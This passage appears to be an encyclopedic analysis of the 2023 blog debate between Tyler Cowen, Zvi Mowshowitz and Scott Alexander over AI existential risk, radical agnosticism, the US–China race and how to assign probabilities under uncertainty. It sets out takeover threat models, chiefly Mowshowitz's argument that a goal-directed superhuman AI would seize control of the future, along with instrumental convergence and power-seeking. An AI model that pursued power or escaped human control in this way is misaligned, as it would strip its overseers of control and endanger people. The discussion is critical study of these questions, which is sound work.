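# Scott Alexander's and Zvi Mowshowitz's Replies to Tyler Cowen on AI Existential Risk, 2023

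## Cowen's essay of March 2023 and its argument

In the last week of March 2023, three American writers argued on their blogs about whether advanced artificial intelligence could end the human race, and what to do if nobody can know. Tyler Cowen is an economist at George Mason University who has written the blog Marginal Revolution with Alex Tabarrok since 2003. Scott Alexander is the pen name of a San Francisco Bay Area psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Zvi Mowshowitz is a former Magic: The Gathering champion who writes a blog mostly about AI. Cowen began the exchange on 27 March with *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, an essay on Marginal Revolution. Mowshowitz replied passage by passage in *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, and by 30 March Alexander had accused Cowen of a fallacy in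 *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*.

All three writers assumed their readers knew certain terms. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is an AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Alignment is the problem of making an AI's aims and conduct fit what people want. The rationalists are the community around Astral Codex Ten and LessWrong, a forum that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. They try to reason with explicit probabilities, and many of them feared AGI long before the public had heard of it. Alexander and Mowshowitz belong to this community, while Cowen is an outsider who knows its arguments well.

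OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and Murray (2023) put its users at more than 100 million by January. On 14 March 2023, OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4. Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4*, reported that the model achieved top-level scores on standardized tests, including the bar exam, but still had some of the old limitations. Cowen posted his essay thirteen days after GPT-4's release.

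The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the "pause letter", appeared shortly after Cowen's essay, though it bears the date 22 March. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and hundreds of others signed it on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Cowen does not mention the letter, so his essay is not a reply to it, though the two recommend opposite courses.

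### A bubble outside history

Cowen, then 61, begins with two conditions that he says have held for his entire life. The United States has dominated much of the world and kept Americans physically safe, and there has been no truly radical technological change. He had argued a version of the second point in *The Great Stagnation* (2011), which described the American economy as stuck on a technological plateau. Because of these conditions, he argues, nearly everyone now alive in the United States has lived in a bubble "outside of history". He exempts people old enough to have experienced some of the Second World War and those drafted for Korea or Vietnam.

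Cowen argues that AI ends the second condition, and adds that biomedicine might too. The first may also end, depending on what happens in Ukraine and Taiwan. He thinks hardly anyone is ready for this, and stresses that people who have never lived through moving history cannot really imagine it, so they reach for consoling stories. He applies the word "copes" to the optimists, the pessimists and "extreme pessimists" such as Yudkowsky. He does not entirely exempt himself, since he later recommends his own framing partly because it helps him come to terms with events.

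The economist Noah Smith objected to this premise the next day. Smith (2023) called the essay very good but said that people had been living with truly radical technological change for over a decade. If he is right, Cowen's readers are less sheltered than Cowen supposes, which somewhat weakens Cowen's diagnosis of mass coping. The objection leaves most of the essay intact, because Cowen's later argument relies on the claim that people cannot return to the old calm, and Smith's account of recent history makes that claim easier to believe.

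### What nobody could foresee

Cowen then turns to older technologies, mainly the printing press. He says it made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but he also connects it with the Wars of Religion, the bloody seventeenth century and the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. He calls it a moot point whether one can blame the press for those. He argues that anyone replaying world history would still take the press "in a heartbeat", because the alternative is poverty and squalor. He says much the same of fire, and imagines an early alarmist who warns that everything will burn.

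These cases contain two lessons, and a person could accept either without the other. The first is that nobody at the start of printing, or of fossil fuels, had any real idea of the changes to come. Cowen thinks people can predict the short-term effects of a radical technology, imperfectly, but not the medium- or long-term ones, and he says this applies to Yudkowsky and to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as much as to the reader's neighbour. The second lesson is that things turned out well on balance.

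Cowen argues from the failure of foresight to a position he calls radical agnosticism. When someone predicts a high existential risk from AGI, he thinks the right response is to deny that anyone can see that far ahead and to treat every specific scenario as "pretty unlikely", rather than to argue back on that person's terms. He grants that extinction is a distant possibility, but says the same of every other future one might try to imagine. Cowen does not take up any technical argument in the essay about how an AI might come to act against people, because he thinks such arguments require knowledge that nobody has.

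Cowen says both that nobody can foresee the outcome and that each scenario is unlikely, but calling a scenario unlikely gives it a rough probability, which the first claim declines to do. In a links post on Marginal Revolution on 30 March 2023, he connected his argument with Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty to which no well-founded probability can be attached. That fits the first claim better than the second. He seems to get from one to the other by picturing a very large number of possible futures, each with a small probability, but he does not spell this out.

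Cowen also offers an explanation of why clever people become pessimists about AI. He writes that it distresses him to read of people arguing themselves into the worry. In his view, destruction is easier than creation, and it is also easier to describe. Explaining how a society with powerful AI would hold together would require foreseeing many adjustments by people, firms and governments, most of which nobody has thought of yet. Cowen can describe the end of it all in one word, "boom!" So anyone who starts from a blank slate and keeps talking will find the good futures harder and harder to picture, while the bad one stays as vivid as before, and will grow more pessimistic as a result.

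At some point, Cowen says, "your inner Hayekian (Popperian?)" has to take over. He leaves the phrase unexplained. Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian economist, held that the knowledge a society runs on is scattered among millions of people, that no single mind can gather it, and that much social order arises without design. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that we cannot predict the future growth of knowledge, and so cannot predict the course of a history that depends on it. Applied to AI, the appeal seems to be roughly that a person's failure to imagine how things would work out is weak evidence that they will not, because hardly anyone could have described beforehand how earlier upheavals would settle down. Cowen's remarks of 30 March support this reading. He complained that Alexander's reply did not engage with historical reasoning or consider Hayek. He also accused the wider camp of people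 arguing about AGI risk of arrogance like that of public health authorities in the pandemic, who in his view thought they had the expertise but were weak at understanding social processes and how the whole picture fits together.

This is a plausible warning about a bias, and it would apply to many subjects besides AI. It gives a reason to trust long pessimistic arguments less than they seem to deserve, but a belief that people reach through bias may still be true. It also applies only to arguments of the form Cowen describes, in which the pessimist cannot see a way through and concludes that there is none. Cowen's only description of the arguments themselves is a joke about nine-part cases built on eight new concepts from eleven-year-old LessWrong posts.

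### Why go ahead

Cowen himself raises the objection that you wouldn't board a plane if you had radical uncertainty about whether it could land. He answers that nobody can choose to stay on the ground, because the calm of the past decades is ending anyway, "and probably pretty soon", through AI, the decline of American power, or both. He therefore thinks people should ask whether they will at least get some benefit from the upheaval, rather than whether to go ahead. A country that does nothing will face the upheaval too and may gain nothing from it.

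The benefits Cowen lists are cheaper and more widely available intelligence, help against other existential risks, and somewhat longer American hegemony, which he calls "a factor of critical importance". The United States led in AI at the time. Cowen expects that if it waited, the world would get a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, and he sees no case for that. He also sees no prospect of an agreement to hold everyone back. He supports this briefly, pointing out that governments could not revive the World Trade Organization, make the United Nations work or stop the war in Ukraine.

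Cowen had already made the same case, with less optimism, in a December 2022 talk at the University of St Andrews, which New Savanna quotes in *Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI* (2023). He said he could see the case for stopping all AI progress if someone had a magic wand that would do it. But nobody has one at the global level, he argued, so the question was whether the United States or China came first. He wanted the United States to win, partly out of partiality and partly on broadly utilitarian grounds.

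Cowen ends the essay by asking what kind of civilization turns away from more intelligence, and whether such a civilization might perish anyway, with or without AI. He concludes that "we should take the plunge", then adds that Americans already have, and that they designed or tolerated a decentralized society so that they could.

### Two claims that come apart

Cowen blends two claims, though a reader could accept either one and reject the other. The first is that nobody can foresee the long run, so forecasts of doom deserve little weight. The second is that disruption will come whatever Americans decide, so they should collect the benefits and stay ahead of China.

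If no one can foresee what AI will bring, nobody has to rebut the pessimists scenario by scenario, and a long chain of reasoning that ends in extinction should not move a listener very far. But that claim does not by itself support going ahead. Somebody who has no idea what AI will bring has no idea whether it will be good, and could build it or wait with equal justification. To argue for taking the plunge, Cowen relies on a forecast about the same future he says no one can see. He writes that, at least where the end of technological calm is concerned, the good will "considerably outweigh the bad".

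Cowen's best defence is probably that this forecast comes from the historical record and not from any theory of AI, since people were right to go ahead with fire and printing even though these looked frightening or incomprehensible. This kind of argument is respectable, but it relies on the second lesson of his history, about results, and his agnosticism adds nothing to it. It also assumes that AI is the same sort of thing as fire and printing, which the essay does not argue for.

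The claim about choice does not depend on agnosticism. Someone who thought the danger very high could accept it, provided the danger was no lower with China in front. The St Andrews talk shows this fairly clearly, because Cowen declined to debate whether AI was too dangerous and recommended going "full steam ahead" regardless. The claim does depend on three political predictions: that development will continue whatever the United States does, that China would take the lead, and that no agreement could restrain both countries. These are also forecasts, but shorter-range ones, and Cowen accepts that people can make those. If they are wrong, the question about the plane remains open, and he has given no other answer to it.

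Even if they hold, "take the plunge" does not follow directly from "stasis is over". Cowen asks whether to "halt or slow down" AI, but his point about stasis deals only with halting. Someone can agree that AI is coming and still care whether it comes this year or in five years. In its pause letter, the Future of Life Institute asked for something of that kind and said it did not mean a pause on AI development in general. Cowen offers very little against a slower pace besides the rivalry with China, so his case depends on that argument more than its few sentences in the essay suggest. He seems to agree. On 30 March he called the China argument "all-critical", and described the fact that "this is all happening anyway" as his critical point.

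### What Cowen conceded

Cowen expects panic and disorientation, large swings of fortune in both directions, and a high "absolute quantity" of bad disruptions. He later endorsed a similar view. The Cato Institute's *AI Must We Act Now* lists him among hundreds of signatories of a statement that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could bring immense wealth along with large-scale job displacement.

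He also supports constructive work on alignment, "just as we do with all other technologies, to improve them", and says he has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures, but gives no names or sums. The programme's best-documented AI venture, a special tranche announced in Marginal Revolution's *AI for Emergent Ventures* (2022) with money from Schmidt Futures, aimed instead to find AI researchers and talent in emerging economies.

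It is hard to say how much Cowen's support for alignment amounts to. At St Andrews he had been gloomy about it, saying that even if alignment worked in 97 percent of cases, which would be a phenomenal success, the remaining 3 percent of hostile systems could still reproduce and take over. It is a little odd that he argued from a specific takeover scenario, given what he would write in March about specific scenarios. He also suspected that the people who obsess over alignment had so far made AI riskier by getting everyone to think about the ways it could do terrible things. The March essay includes neither point and treats alignment as ordinary product improvement.

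In May 2023 The Free Press, an online publication, reprinted the essay as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. The introduction, signed "BW", mentions that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had quit Google that week and was warning against scaling the technology up further. It summarizes Cowen's argument as the claim that AI "cannot and will not be stopped". The title and introduction both emphasize the claim about choice, and radical agnosticism appears only in the body. The body is almost unchanged and does not respond to Mowshowitz or Alexander. One addition defines AGI as the point at which an AI is so good that "it's indistinguishable from human intelligence". This definition refers to human-level intelligence, whereas Mowshowitz had written of intelligence exceeding that of humans "in strength and speed, likely vastly so".

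## Mowshowitz's point-by-point reply

Mowshowitz shares most of Cowen's outlook. He wants more economic growth and less regulation, and complains that Americans obstruct housing, clean energy projects and new medicines. He thinks almost every invention of the past ten thousand years was good, and that most of the technologies people stopped or slowed would have been good too, with exceptions such as bioweapons. He also calls GPT-4's direct risks fully acceptable, "except for the risk of what comes after". He writes that he has no hope of preventing GPT-5 and knows nobody who does.

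Mowshowitz objects only to AI above some threshold of capability, so Cowen cannot attribute this reply to a general fear of technology. Fire and the printing press increased what people could do, but people still decided how to use them. Mowshowitz thinks a sufficiently capable AI would make the decisions itself, which makes past tools a poor guide to it.

### How people would lose control

Mowshowitz's central argument runs roughly like this:

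1. Someone builds a system that is more intelligent than people, works faster and can make copies of itself.
2. Someone gives some version of it a goal.
3. Whatever the goal is, the most reliable way to achieve it is to take control of the future.
4. The system is able to take control, so it does.
5. Few of the futures that could follow contain much that people value.

Mowshowitz doesn't think it matters whether AI without goals is possible, because developers were already building tools to turn GPT into an agent, a system that acts to achieve a goal. The claim about control is a version of instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) attributes the standard definition to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and notes that most of the proposed aims are forms of seeking power.

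On the last step, Mowshowitz argues that the Earth suits people because they have been shaping it, with no rival intelligence working against them. He says most possible arrangements of matter and most possible minds contain little that people would care about, so a good future is unlikely unless someone deliberately works toward it. He thinks the chance of disaster is far too high to call a "distant possibility", though he does not put it at 99 percent.

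### Whether this is a "specific scenario"

Cowen had advised treating every specific scenario as unlikely. Mowshowitz questions what counts as specific, and argues that the good outcomes do, since they require particular things to go right. If vastly more advanced aliens arrived tomorrow and did not care about us, he says, we could predict the result without knowing anything about their weapons. He holds his core claim about AI with similar confidence, and compares it to the rule that raising a price lowers the quantity sold. His argument does not depend on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself to become more capable.

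Mowshowitz calls the argument robust because many routes lead to the same outcome. That seems correct, since a story becomes less likely with every added detail and he adds few. But his premises are still predictions, and an agnostic could deny several of them.

The claim that people will give AI systems goals is fairly safe, since it is the kind of short-range forecast Cowen accepts. Mowshowitz barely argues for the much less safe claim that the system will be able to take control. He writes that it will do so if this is within its powers, and adds, "Which it will be." An agnostic could answer that this depends on how everyone else responds, including governments, firms and other AI systems, which nobody can foresee. Mowshowitz would probably reply that even if AIs held each other in check, people would no longer run the world.

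*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates the claim that power would help agents achieve most goals from the claim that they will actually pursue it. The second is much harder to establish, because agents have several goals and are not always willing to sacrifice the rest for one. Most people could achieve more of their aims as head of state, but hardly any try to become one. Mowshowitz partly answers this by arguing that people will quite often give AIs ambitious, open-ended goals unless someone prevents it. That makes a dangerous system somewhere more likely, but it is a weaker claim than saying that AIs seek power by default.

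Even a strong default tendency could be harmless if developers could remove it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* separates the question of whether AI has undesirable tendencies by default from whether anyone can be sure of eliminating them before deployment. Mowshowitz thinks eliminating them is extremely difficult, but says the detailed reasons are beyond the scope of his post. So a reader who, like Cowen, is unwilling to go into the technical arguments has to take this claim on trust.

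Counting possible minds does not settle the question either, because developers do not choose a mind at random. They train systems on human writing and reward behaviour that people like, and nobody knew in 2023 how far the effects of this training would carry over to much more capable systems. An agnostic can fairly say that there is no neutral way to weigh the possibilities, but this is as much a problem for optimists as for pessimists.

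Suppose the argument needs four uncertain claims, each 70 percent likely given the ones before it. (These numbers and the ones below are invented for illustration and are not Mowshowitz's.) The conclusion then has a probability of about 24 percent. If each claim is only 30 percent likely, the probability falls below 1 percent. An agnostic who calls the danger distant needs numbers like the second set, and he can't justify them just by saying that the future is hard to foresee.

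Mowshowitz ends his reply with a list of five disagreements, two of which centre on this argument. One is about particular disaster scenarios, such as an AGI that wins before anyone knows there is a contest. He considers these much more likely than Cowen does, but says he is not relying on them. The other, which he does rely on, is about whether most of the remaining outcomes are also bad.

In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had debated Cowen at an Emergent Ventures conference, agreed with him that there is tremendous uncertainty and put little weight on any specific scenario. He was still worried because he thought nobody knew how to keep superhuman systems under reliable control, which he compared to building nuclear weapons without a trustworthy way to command them. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5 percent over twenty years.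 That is far more optimistic than Mowshowitz's view, but most people would still not ignore a risk that high.

### Whether anyone can see that far

A third disagreement is about whether people can predict anything useful about the long run. Mowshowitz thinks they can, and takes Cowen to deny it. Cowen had used fire as an example of a technology whose effects nobody foresaw. Mowshowitz answers that how foreseeable they were depends on the detail required. He argues that an early observer could have guessed that people with fire would harness more of nature, multiply, dominate the Earth and destroy much of what other animals value.

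He finds this forecast in the Greek myth of Prometheus. In the version he learned, the gods forbade humans to have fire because it would let them keep improving their abilities until they displaced the gods, as the gods had displaced the Titans. He says this is what happened in every important sense. The myth is useful for getting readers to consider a new technology from the point of view of those who lose by it, whereas Cowen asks only whether fire was good for the people who had it. But it is weak evidence about forecasting, because the Greeks who told the story had always had fire and knew how things had turned out. Mowshowitz also guesses that many people in 1440 made good broad predictions about printing, but he names none.

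In a more recent example, Aschenbrenner writes that a year earlier Cowen had responded to the suggestion that AGI might come soon by saying that such forecasts made his head hurt, and that AI then advanced faster than Cowen expected. This shows that Cowen was too quick to call one question about AI unanswerable, but the question of extinction may still be unanswerable, because it is easier to predict when a technology will arrive than what it will do.

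Mowshowitz traces Cowen's position to *Stubborn Attachments*, the 2018 book in which Cowen argues that societies should hold firmly to sustainable economic growth and absolute human rights. Mowshowitz takes its lesson to be that nobody can steer the distant future, so people should stop pretending they can and promote growth. This reading has some support in Cowen's lead essay in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, where he writes that the distant future is not easy to forecast and recommends investing in institutions, norms and rules that would be useful in many different futures.

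Cowen was less agnostic than Mowshowitz makes him out to be. In the 2018 Conversations with Tyler episode *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)*, he stressed that growth has to be sustainable. He said that earlier drafts of *Stubborn Attachments* had much more material on existential risk, which he never repudiated but cut because other books covered it. He also gave long-range odds, including at least a 10 percent chance that civilization would collapse within a thousand years into something much poorer and more violent. And he accepted that if civilization might end quite soon, maximizing growth would no longer be the right guide. Mowshowitz thinks AI may have put us in that situation, so he could have argued from Cowen's own rule.

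When Wiblin asked about genetic engineering in the same interview, Cowen answered that most people should be "deeply agnostic and also somewhat worried". He reasoned that civilization was doing fairly well by past standards, so an event that might matter more than nuclear weapons was more a reason to worry than to cheer. In 2023 he was just as agnostic about AI but drew nearly the opposite conclusion, probably because he believed the period of calm was ending anyway.

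An older paper of Cowen's is a bigger problem for his argument. *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* (2006) argues that radical uncertainty about the distant future should not stop us from judging actions by their consequences. One of its cases is a bomber about to detonate a nuclear device in Manhattan. We can't know how the explosion would change the world centuries from now, but we should stop the bomber anyway, because a large enough immediate event outweighs that uncertainty. Cowen extends the case to an attack that would devastate the entire world.

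Cowen also considers commanders who must choose between two invasion beaches. They know that beach A is better if there is a windstorm, which is very unlikely, and otherwise have no idea which is better. He says they should choose beach A, because even a slight idea about a major consequence counts. By this reasoning, a small chance that the pessimists are right would be enough to favour caution if we knew of nothing that favoured going ahead. But in 2023 Cowen thought the benefits of AI and the danger of a Chinese lead favoured going ahead. The paper therefore doesn't commit him to slowing down, but by its reasoning he must still weigh those considerations against the chance of extinction, even if that chance is hard to estimate.

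### Whether recent decades were calm

Mowshowitz also doubts that Americans have been living outside history. Within his lifetime, people went from using rotary telephones to spending most of the day on phones and computers. He thinks that hardly any event changed daily life as quickly as the pandemic did in March 2020, and that nearly all of those changes were for the worse.

Smith developed the same objection later that year in *How technology has already changed the world in my lifetime* (2023). Since his childhood around 1990, he writes, people have almost stopped getting lost, dating apps have become a main way of meeting a partner, and answers that once required a library now take seconds. Economists who see a slowdown usually look at productivity, which he thinks misses changes in how people spend their time and form relationships. The dispute is partly about what "radical" means,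 and Smith still agrees with Cowen that people should embrace AI. The dispute matters more to Mowshowitz, because Cowen uses the end of the calm to justify taking risks, and someone who has already lived through a good deal of upheaval has less reason to risk ruin for more of it.

### The aeroplane and the race with China

The remaining disagreement is whether the course is already fixed. Asked about boarding an unsafe plane, Cowen had said that nobody can stay on the ground. Mowshowitz replies that he would refuse to board even with 90 percent confidence in a safe landing, and that if he were told everyone would have to fly eventually, he would start working on air safety. This is a good answer to Cowen's claim that the calm is ending, but a weaker one to his concern that China may develop AI first and expose everyone to the risk.

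According to Aschenbrenner, Cowen complained that neither Mowshowitz nor Alexander had addressed the China argument. That is unfair to Mowshowitz, who gave it several paragraphs. He says that treating the race as inevitable will make it faster and less safe. He doubts that China could do more than imitate American work, but gives no support for this forecast. He does not think coordination is hopeless, though he admits he has no plan for it. Cowen had been more hopeful in 2018, when he told Wiblin that there was a remarkable amount of international cooperation on nuclear weapons, though it was highly imperfect.

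Mowshowitz mainly argues that the race between America and China has no bearing on how dangerous AI is. He supposes, without endorsing the numbers, that everyone dies with 50 percent probability if America quickly builds AGI and with 75 percent probability if China builds it instead. On those figures, America should go first if there is no third option, and Mowshowitz accepts that there might not be one. But there would still be a 50 percent chance that everyone dies, and he objects to treating that risk as undefined "and therefore almost zero".

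The figures also allow a third option, an agreement to hold back. As an illustration that does not come from Mowshowitz, suppose that a successful agreement would mean a 10 percent risk, and that a failed attempt would let China get ahead and mean a 75 percent risk. If the chance of success is p, the overall risk of trying is 10p + 75(1 − p) percent, which is below 50 percent only when p is greater than 25/65, or about 38 percent. Someone who gave an agreement a 20 percent chance would be right to race, since trying for one would carry a 62 percent risk.

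Whether talks are worth trying depends heavily on how much America would lose if they failed. If failure left America close to the front and the risk at 55 percent, a chance of success above about 11 percent would justify trying. Cowen gives reasons to think an agreement is unlikely, but he does not discuss how large that loss would be.

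## Alexander's charge of a fallacy and the dispute over probabilities

Alexander says little about AI itself in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He criticizes the fallacy of starting from the premise that the situation is completely uncertain and nobody has any idea how it could go, and concluding, "Therefore, it'll be fine."

Alexander says people made this mistake for years about when AI would arrive. They had no idea when it would come, so they assumed it would not be soon. Then GPT-4 was released, and he thinks it sort of qualifies as the AGI that most people had expected to be decades away.

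Alexander puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 33 percent. He expects that humanity will probably survive and that Cowen will then get to tease him about it. He says Cowen's argument would still be bad even if AI turned out to be the best thing that ever happened. That seems right, since a bad inference can have a true conclusion.

### Three routes to a low number

Alexander says he normally looks for the strongest version of an opponent's case, but had trouble finding one for Cowen's. He offers three guesses and rejects them all.

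Perhaps Cowen is relying on a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar past cases. The argument would then be that nothing has killed humanity so far and the future is too uncertain for strong arguments that AI will, so the estimated probability should stay very low. Alexander answers by imagining a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody would know what would happen, but nobody sensible would conclude that there was no need to worry. No such starship has ever come, so there is no base rate for one, and he says the same of AI that is more intelligent than people.

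An estimate of risk based on past cases depends on which cases are counted. Alexander counts about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none of which killed everyone, for a rate of about 0 percent. He also counts about a dozen occasions on which a more intelligent species followed a less intelligent one, starting with Australopithecus and Homo habilis, and says the newcomer wiped out its predecessor every time, for a rate of about 100 percent. LessWrong users call this "reference class tennis", a reference class being the set of past cases chosen for comparison. Choosing one set over another requires an argument, and Alexander says Cowen hasn't given one.

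Neither reference class is very good. Earlier hominids did not design their successors, and where one species gradually evolved into another, the new species did not wipe out the old one. Humanity's survival of past inventions doesn't show that their risk was negligible. If each of a hundred inventions had carried a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, humanity would still have had about a 37 percent chance of surviving them all (0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times). One class could still be better than the other, and Cowen's stress on history amounts to a claim that past technologies are the better comparison. He would have to argue for that claim, but he mostly assumes it.

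Alexander also guesses that Cowen may be counting scenarios, so that if extinction is one of a hundred possible futures, its chance is 1 percent. This guess fits the wording best, since Cowen had put AGI risk "on a par" with other distant possibilities. In Alexander's starship example, the aliens may want to study us, buy uranium, convert us to their religion or colonize Venus, and anyone who kept adding to the list could push the chance of slaughter below half a percent. The method works only if the scenarios are equally specific and equally likely. Alexander asks whether aliens whose religion obliges them to give gingerbread cookies to one civilization every 555 galactic years count as one scenario in the same way as "the aliens want to study us".

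Alexander's remaining guess is that Cowen assigns zero probability to anything that nobody can prove. Alexander compares this with doctors who found no study showing that the new coronavirus spread between people and told the public to relax, although they had no evidence that it couldn't. Cowen's essay doesn't commit him to this view, because he calls extinction distant but not impossible. Both men compared the other side to pandemic experts, Alexander to those who treated a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, and Cowen to those who knew their own field but misjudged society.

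Alexander wants Cowen to put a number on "distant possibility." He asks whether it means 33 percent, 1 percent, or the 5 to 10 percent that a survey by the researcher Katja Grace suggested was the median among AI researchers. He suspects that Cowen has no figure in mind and likes the phrase because it lets him sound open-minded while telling people not to worry. This suspicion is harsh, but the phrase can describe both a one in ten chance and a one in ten thousand chance, and those call for very different policies.

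Estimates have changed since 2023, but the dispute remains unsettled. Alexander had lowered his estimate to 20 percent by 2024. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) cites a newer survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, conducted in 2024. Over half gave at least a 10 percent chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.

### Whether ignorance means 50 percent

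Alexander also says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it a probability of 50 percent. He adds that anyone who gives a different figure is relying on something besides uncertainty and has to argue for it.

The rule is old, and so are the objections to it. The economist William Stanley Jevons gave a probability of one half to the statement "A Platythliptic Coefficient is positive", which is about as meaningless as Alexander's example. John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), asked whether a person who knows no Arabic should consider every statement in Arabic as likely to be true as false. He also refuted the rule with the example of a book whose colour is completely unknown. The rule gives a 50 percent chance that the book is red, a 50 percent chance that it is black and a 50 percent chance that it is blue.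 Only one of these can be true, so their chances can't add up to more than 100 percent, but they add up to 150.

The same thing happens with AI. It might kill everyone, leave people alive but powerless, or leave them in charge. Under Alexander's rule, someone with no knowledge would have to give each outcome 50 percent, for a total of 150 percent. Giving each a third fixes the total, but it lowers the chance of extinction from 50 percent to 33 merely because survival was split into two cases. Splitting survival into ninety-nine cases would lower it to 1 percent. Alexander criticized counting scenarios for this same fault, but his own rule is also a way of counting them, with the number fixed at two.

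Another of Keynes's examples does not involve rival claims. If "this is red" and "this is a red book" each have a probability of one half, then the object must be a book if it is red. Likewise, someone who gave a probability of 50 percent to both "AI will kill everyone" and "AI will kill everyone on a Tuesday" would have to be certain that if AI kills everyone, it will do so on a Tuesday.

Alexander later gave a better example in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). Somebody sorts the outcomes of an unknown process into two bins and arbitrarily calls one "heads", without revealing which. A listener is then correct to put the chance of heads at 50 percent, because swapping the labels would not change what the listener knows. "Extinction" and "no extinction" are not interchangeable in this way.

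He also says in that post that 50 percent is only for people who know nothing, and that nobody knows nothing about AI. Everyone knows that most technologies don't destroy the world, and he says this alone should produce a low starting estimate, though AI is more likely to do it than a new way of cracking walnuts. This is fairly close to the base-rate argument he had dismissed as tennis a year earlier. He still thinks the comparison with other technologies can't settle the probability, but he gives it some weight, which is part of what Cowen wanted.

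Although the rule fails, Alexander's demand for reasons still stands. The logician George Boole, whom Keynes quotes, held that the right way to represent complete ignorance is the indefinite expression 0/0, not one half. A radical agnostic could agree. But because 0/0 is not a small number, an agnostic who follows Boole has no basis for calling extinction unlikely, and one who does call it unlikely needs reasons. Alexander also needs reasons for his estimate of 33 percent, but he says only that he has thought about the question a lot.

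### The charge of misrepresentation

Cowen responded on 30 March in *Thursday assorted links*. He wrote that he was a big fan of Alexander's, but that the post was "a gross misrepresentation of what I wrote" and that the argument it attributed to him was not his. He said Alexander had left out China, the point that AI was coming anyway, the idea that nobody can do more for safety until more of the progress is visible, and the bias toward gloom in long rationalist essays. Alexander wrote an answer and linked it in *Open Thread 270* along with Cowen's original post, since part of the dispute was whether he had misunderstood that post.

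Cowen has good reason to object to how Alexander quotes him. Alexander reproduces the passages on printing, fossil fuels and fire, and the one about people arguing themselves into worry. He then skips from Cowen's remark that AGI risk "simply should not impress you very much" to "So we should take the plunge," omitting five paragraphs of the Marginal Revolution essay. Those paragraphs discuss the unsafe plane, the end of stasis, the benefits of AI, the rivalry with China and the self-confidence of American civilization. Cowen's conclusion depends largely on these points, but Alexander's version makes it seem to depend on ignorance alone.

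Alexander also omits Cowen's support for alignment research. "It'll be fine" is a poor summary of an essay that predicts panic and a great deal of disruption. Someone who read only Alexander's post would not learn that Cowen had any other argument for going ahead.

The missing passages don't strengthen the argument that Alexander attacked, though. The end of stasis and China's position in the race have no bearing on how likely extinction is. Paying for alignment research suggests that Cowen took the danger somewhat seriously, but it isn't a reason to think the danger is small. One omitted sentence, in which Cowen recommends radical agnosticism, would even have helped Alexander, because it contains the disputed inference in its plainest form. The omissions are therefore unfair to Cowen's claim about choice, which Alexander never answers, but Cowen's claim about knowledge is just as weak with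 the passages included.

Cowen's complaint about bias is a better argument. Alexander quotes Cowen's passage on why destruction is easier to describe than creation but doesn't respond to it, though it applies to his own 33 percent estimate as much as to anyone else's.

### What Knight meant by uncertainty

Cowen also said that Alexander had failed to consider Knightian uncertainty. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, wanted to explain why businesses make profits at all. He argued that if firms knew the odds of every outcome, they could treat losses as an ordinary cost. A champagne maker, for example, can't tell which bottles will burst but knows roughly what proportion will, and includes the loss in its prices. In Knight's account, profit arises where nobody can estimate the odds in this way.

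Knight uses "risk" for odds that people can measure and "uncertainty" for those they can't. A gambler can calculate the odds for a fair die without throwing it. An insurer can't calculate the odds of a fire that way, but can count past fires in similar buildings. A manufacturer considering enlarging his factory can do neither, because too few cases resemble his, so he has to rely on what Knight calls an estimate.

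Extinction from AI clearly belongs in the same category as the factory example. Knight also anticipated reference class tennis. He says nothing is absolutely unique, so people can always form a class of similar cases "if the bars are let down" and they accept a loose enough similarity.

But Knight doesn't tell anyone to stop estimating. He stresses that people do judge probabilities in such cases, and that a businessman is likely to judge how far to trust his own estimate as well. He also partly agrees with Alexander about ignorance. A man who has to bet on the colour of a ball, and knows only that the urn contains red and black ones, must act as if the chances were equal. Knight objects to treating an estimate as an objective measurement, which he calls "fatally misleading". On Knight's terms, Alexander may say 33 percent to report how strongly he believes something, but the figure isn't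 an objective measurement like those in an insurer's table.

Knight says that someone facing a one-off decision has no reason to act differently just because he can't measure the odds. He qualifies this by adding that an intelligent person seldom regards a decision as completely isolated, except when someone's life or whole fortune depends on it. Extinction would take everyone's life at once, leaving no later decisions that could make up the loss. So Cowen was invoking Knight's distinction in the kind of case where, by Knight's reasoning, it should matter least to what people do.

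Someone who declines to name a probability of extinction can still act as though it were below a certain level. Suppose, with invented figures, that a delay would cut the risk by a tenth, and that someone considers extinction a thousand times as bad as the delay. The delay is then worthwhile if the risk is above 1 percent, because cutting a 1 percent risk by a tenth removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction, which is as bad as the delay. A person who accepts those figures and still refuses the delay is acting as though the risk were below 1 percent, whether or not he believes in probabilities. He could instead deny that a delay would reduce the risk at all, as Cowen does in his argument about China, but that argument doesn't depend on Knightian uncertainty.

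Some later decision theorists hold that people facing unmeasurable uncertainty should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule would favour holding back on AI if doing so made everyone safe. But if Cowen is right that somebody will build it anyway, the worst outcome is much the same either way, so the rule gives little guidance.

### Ngo's two norms

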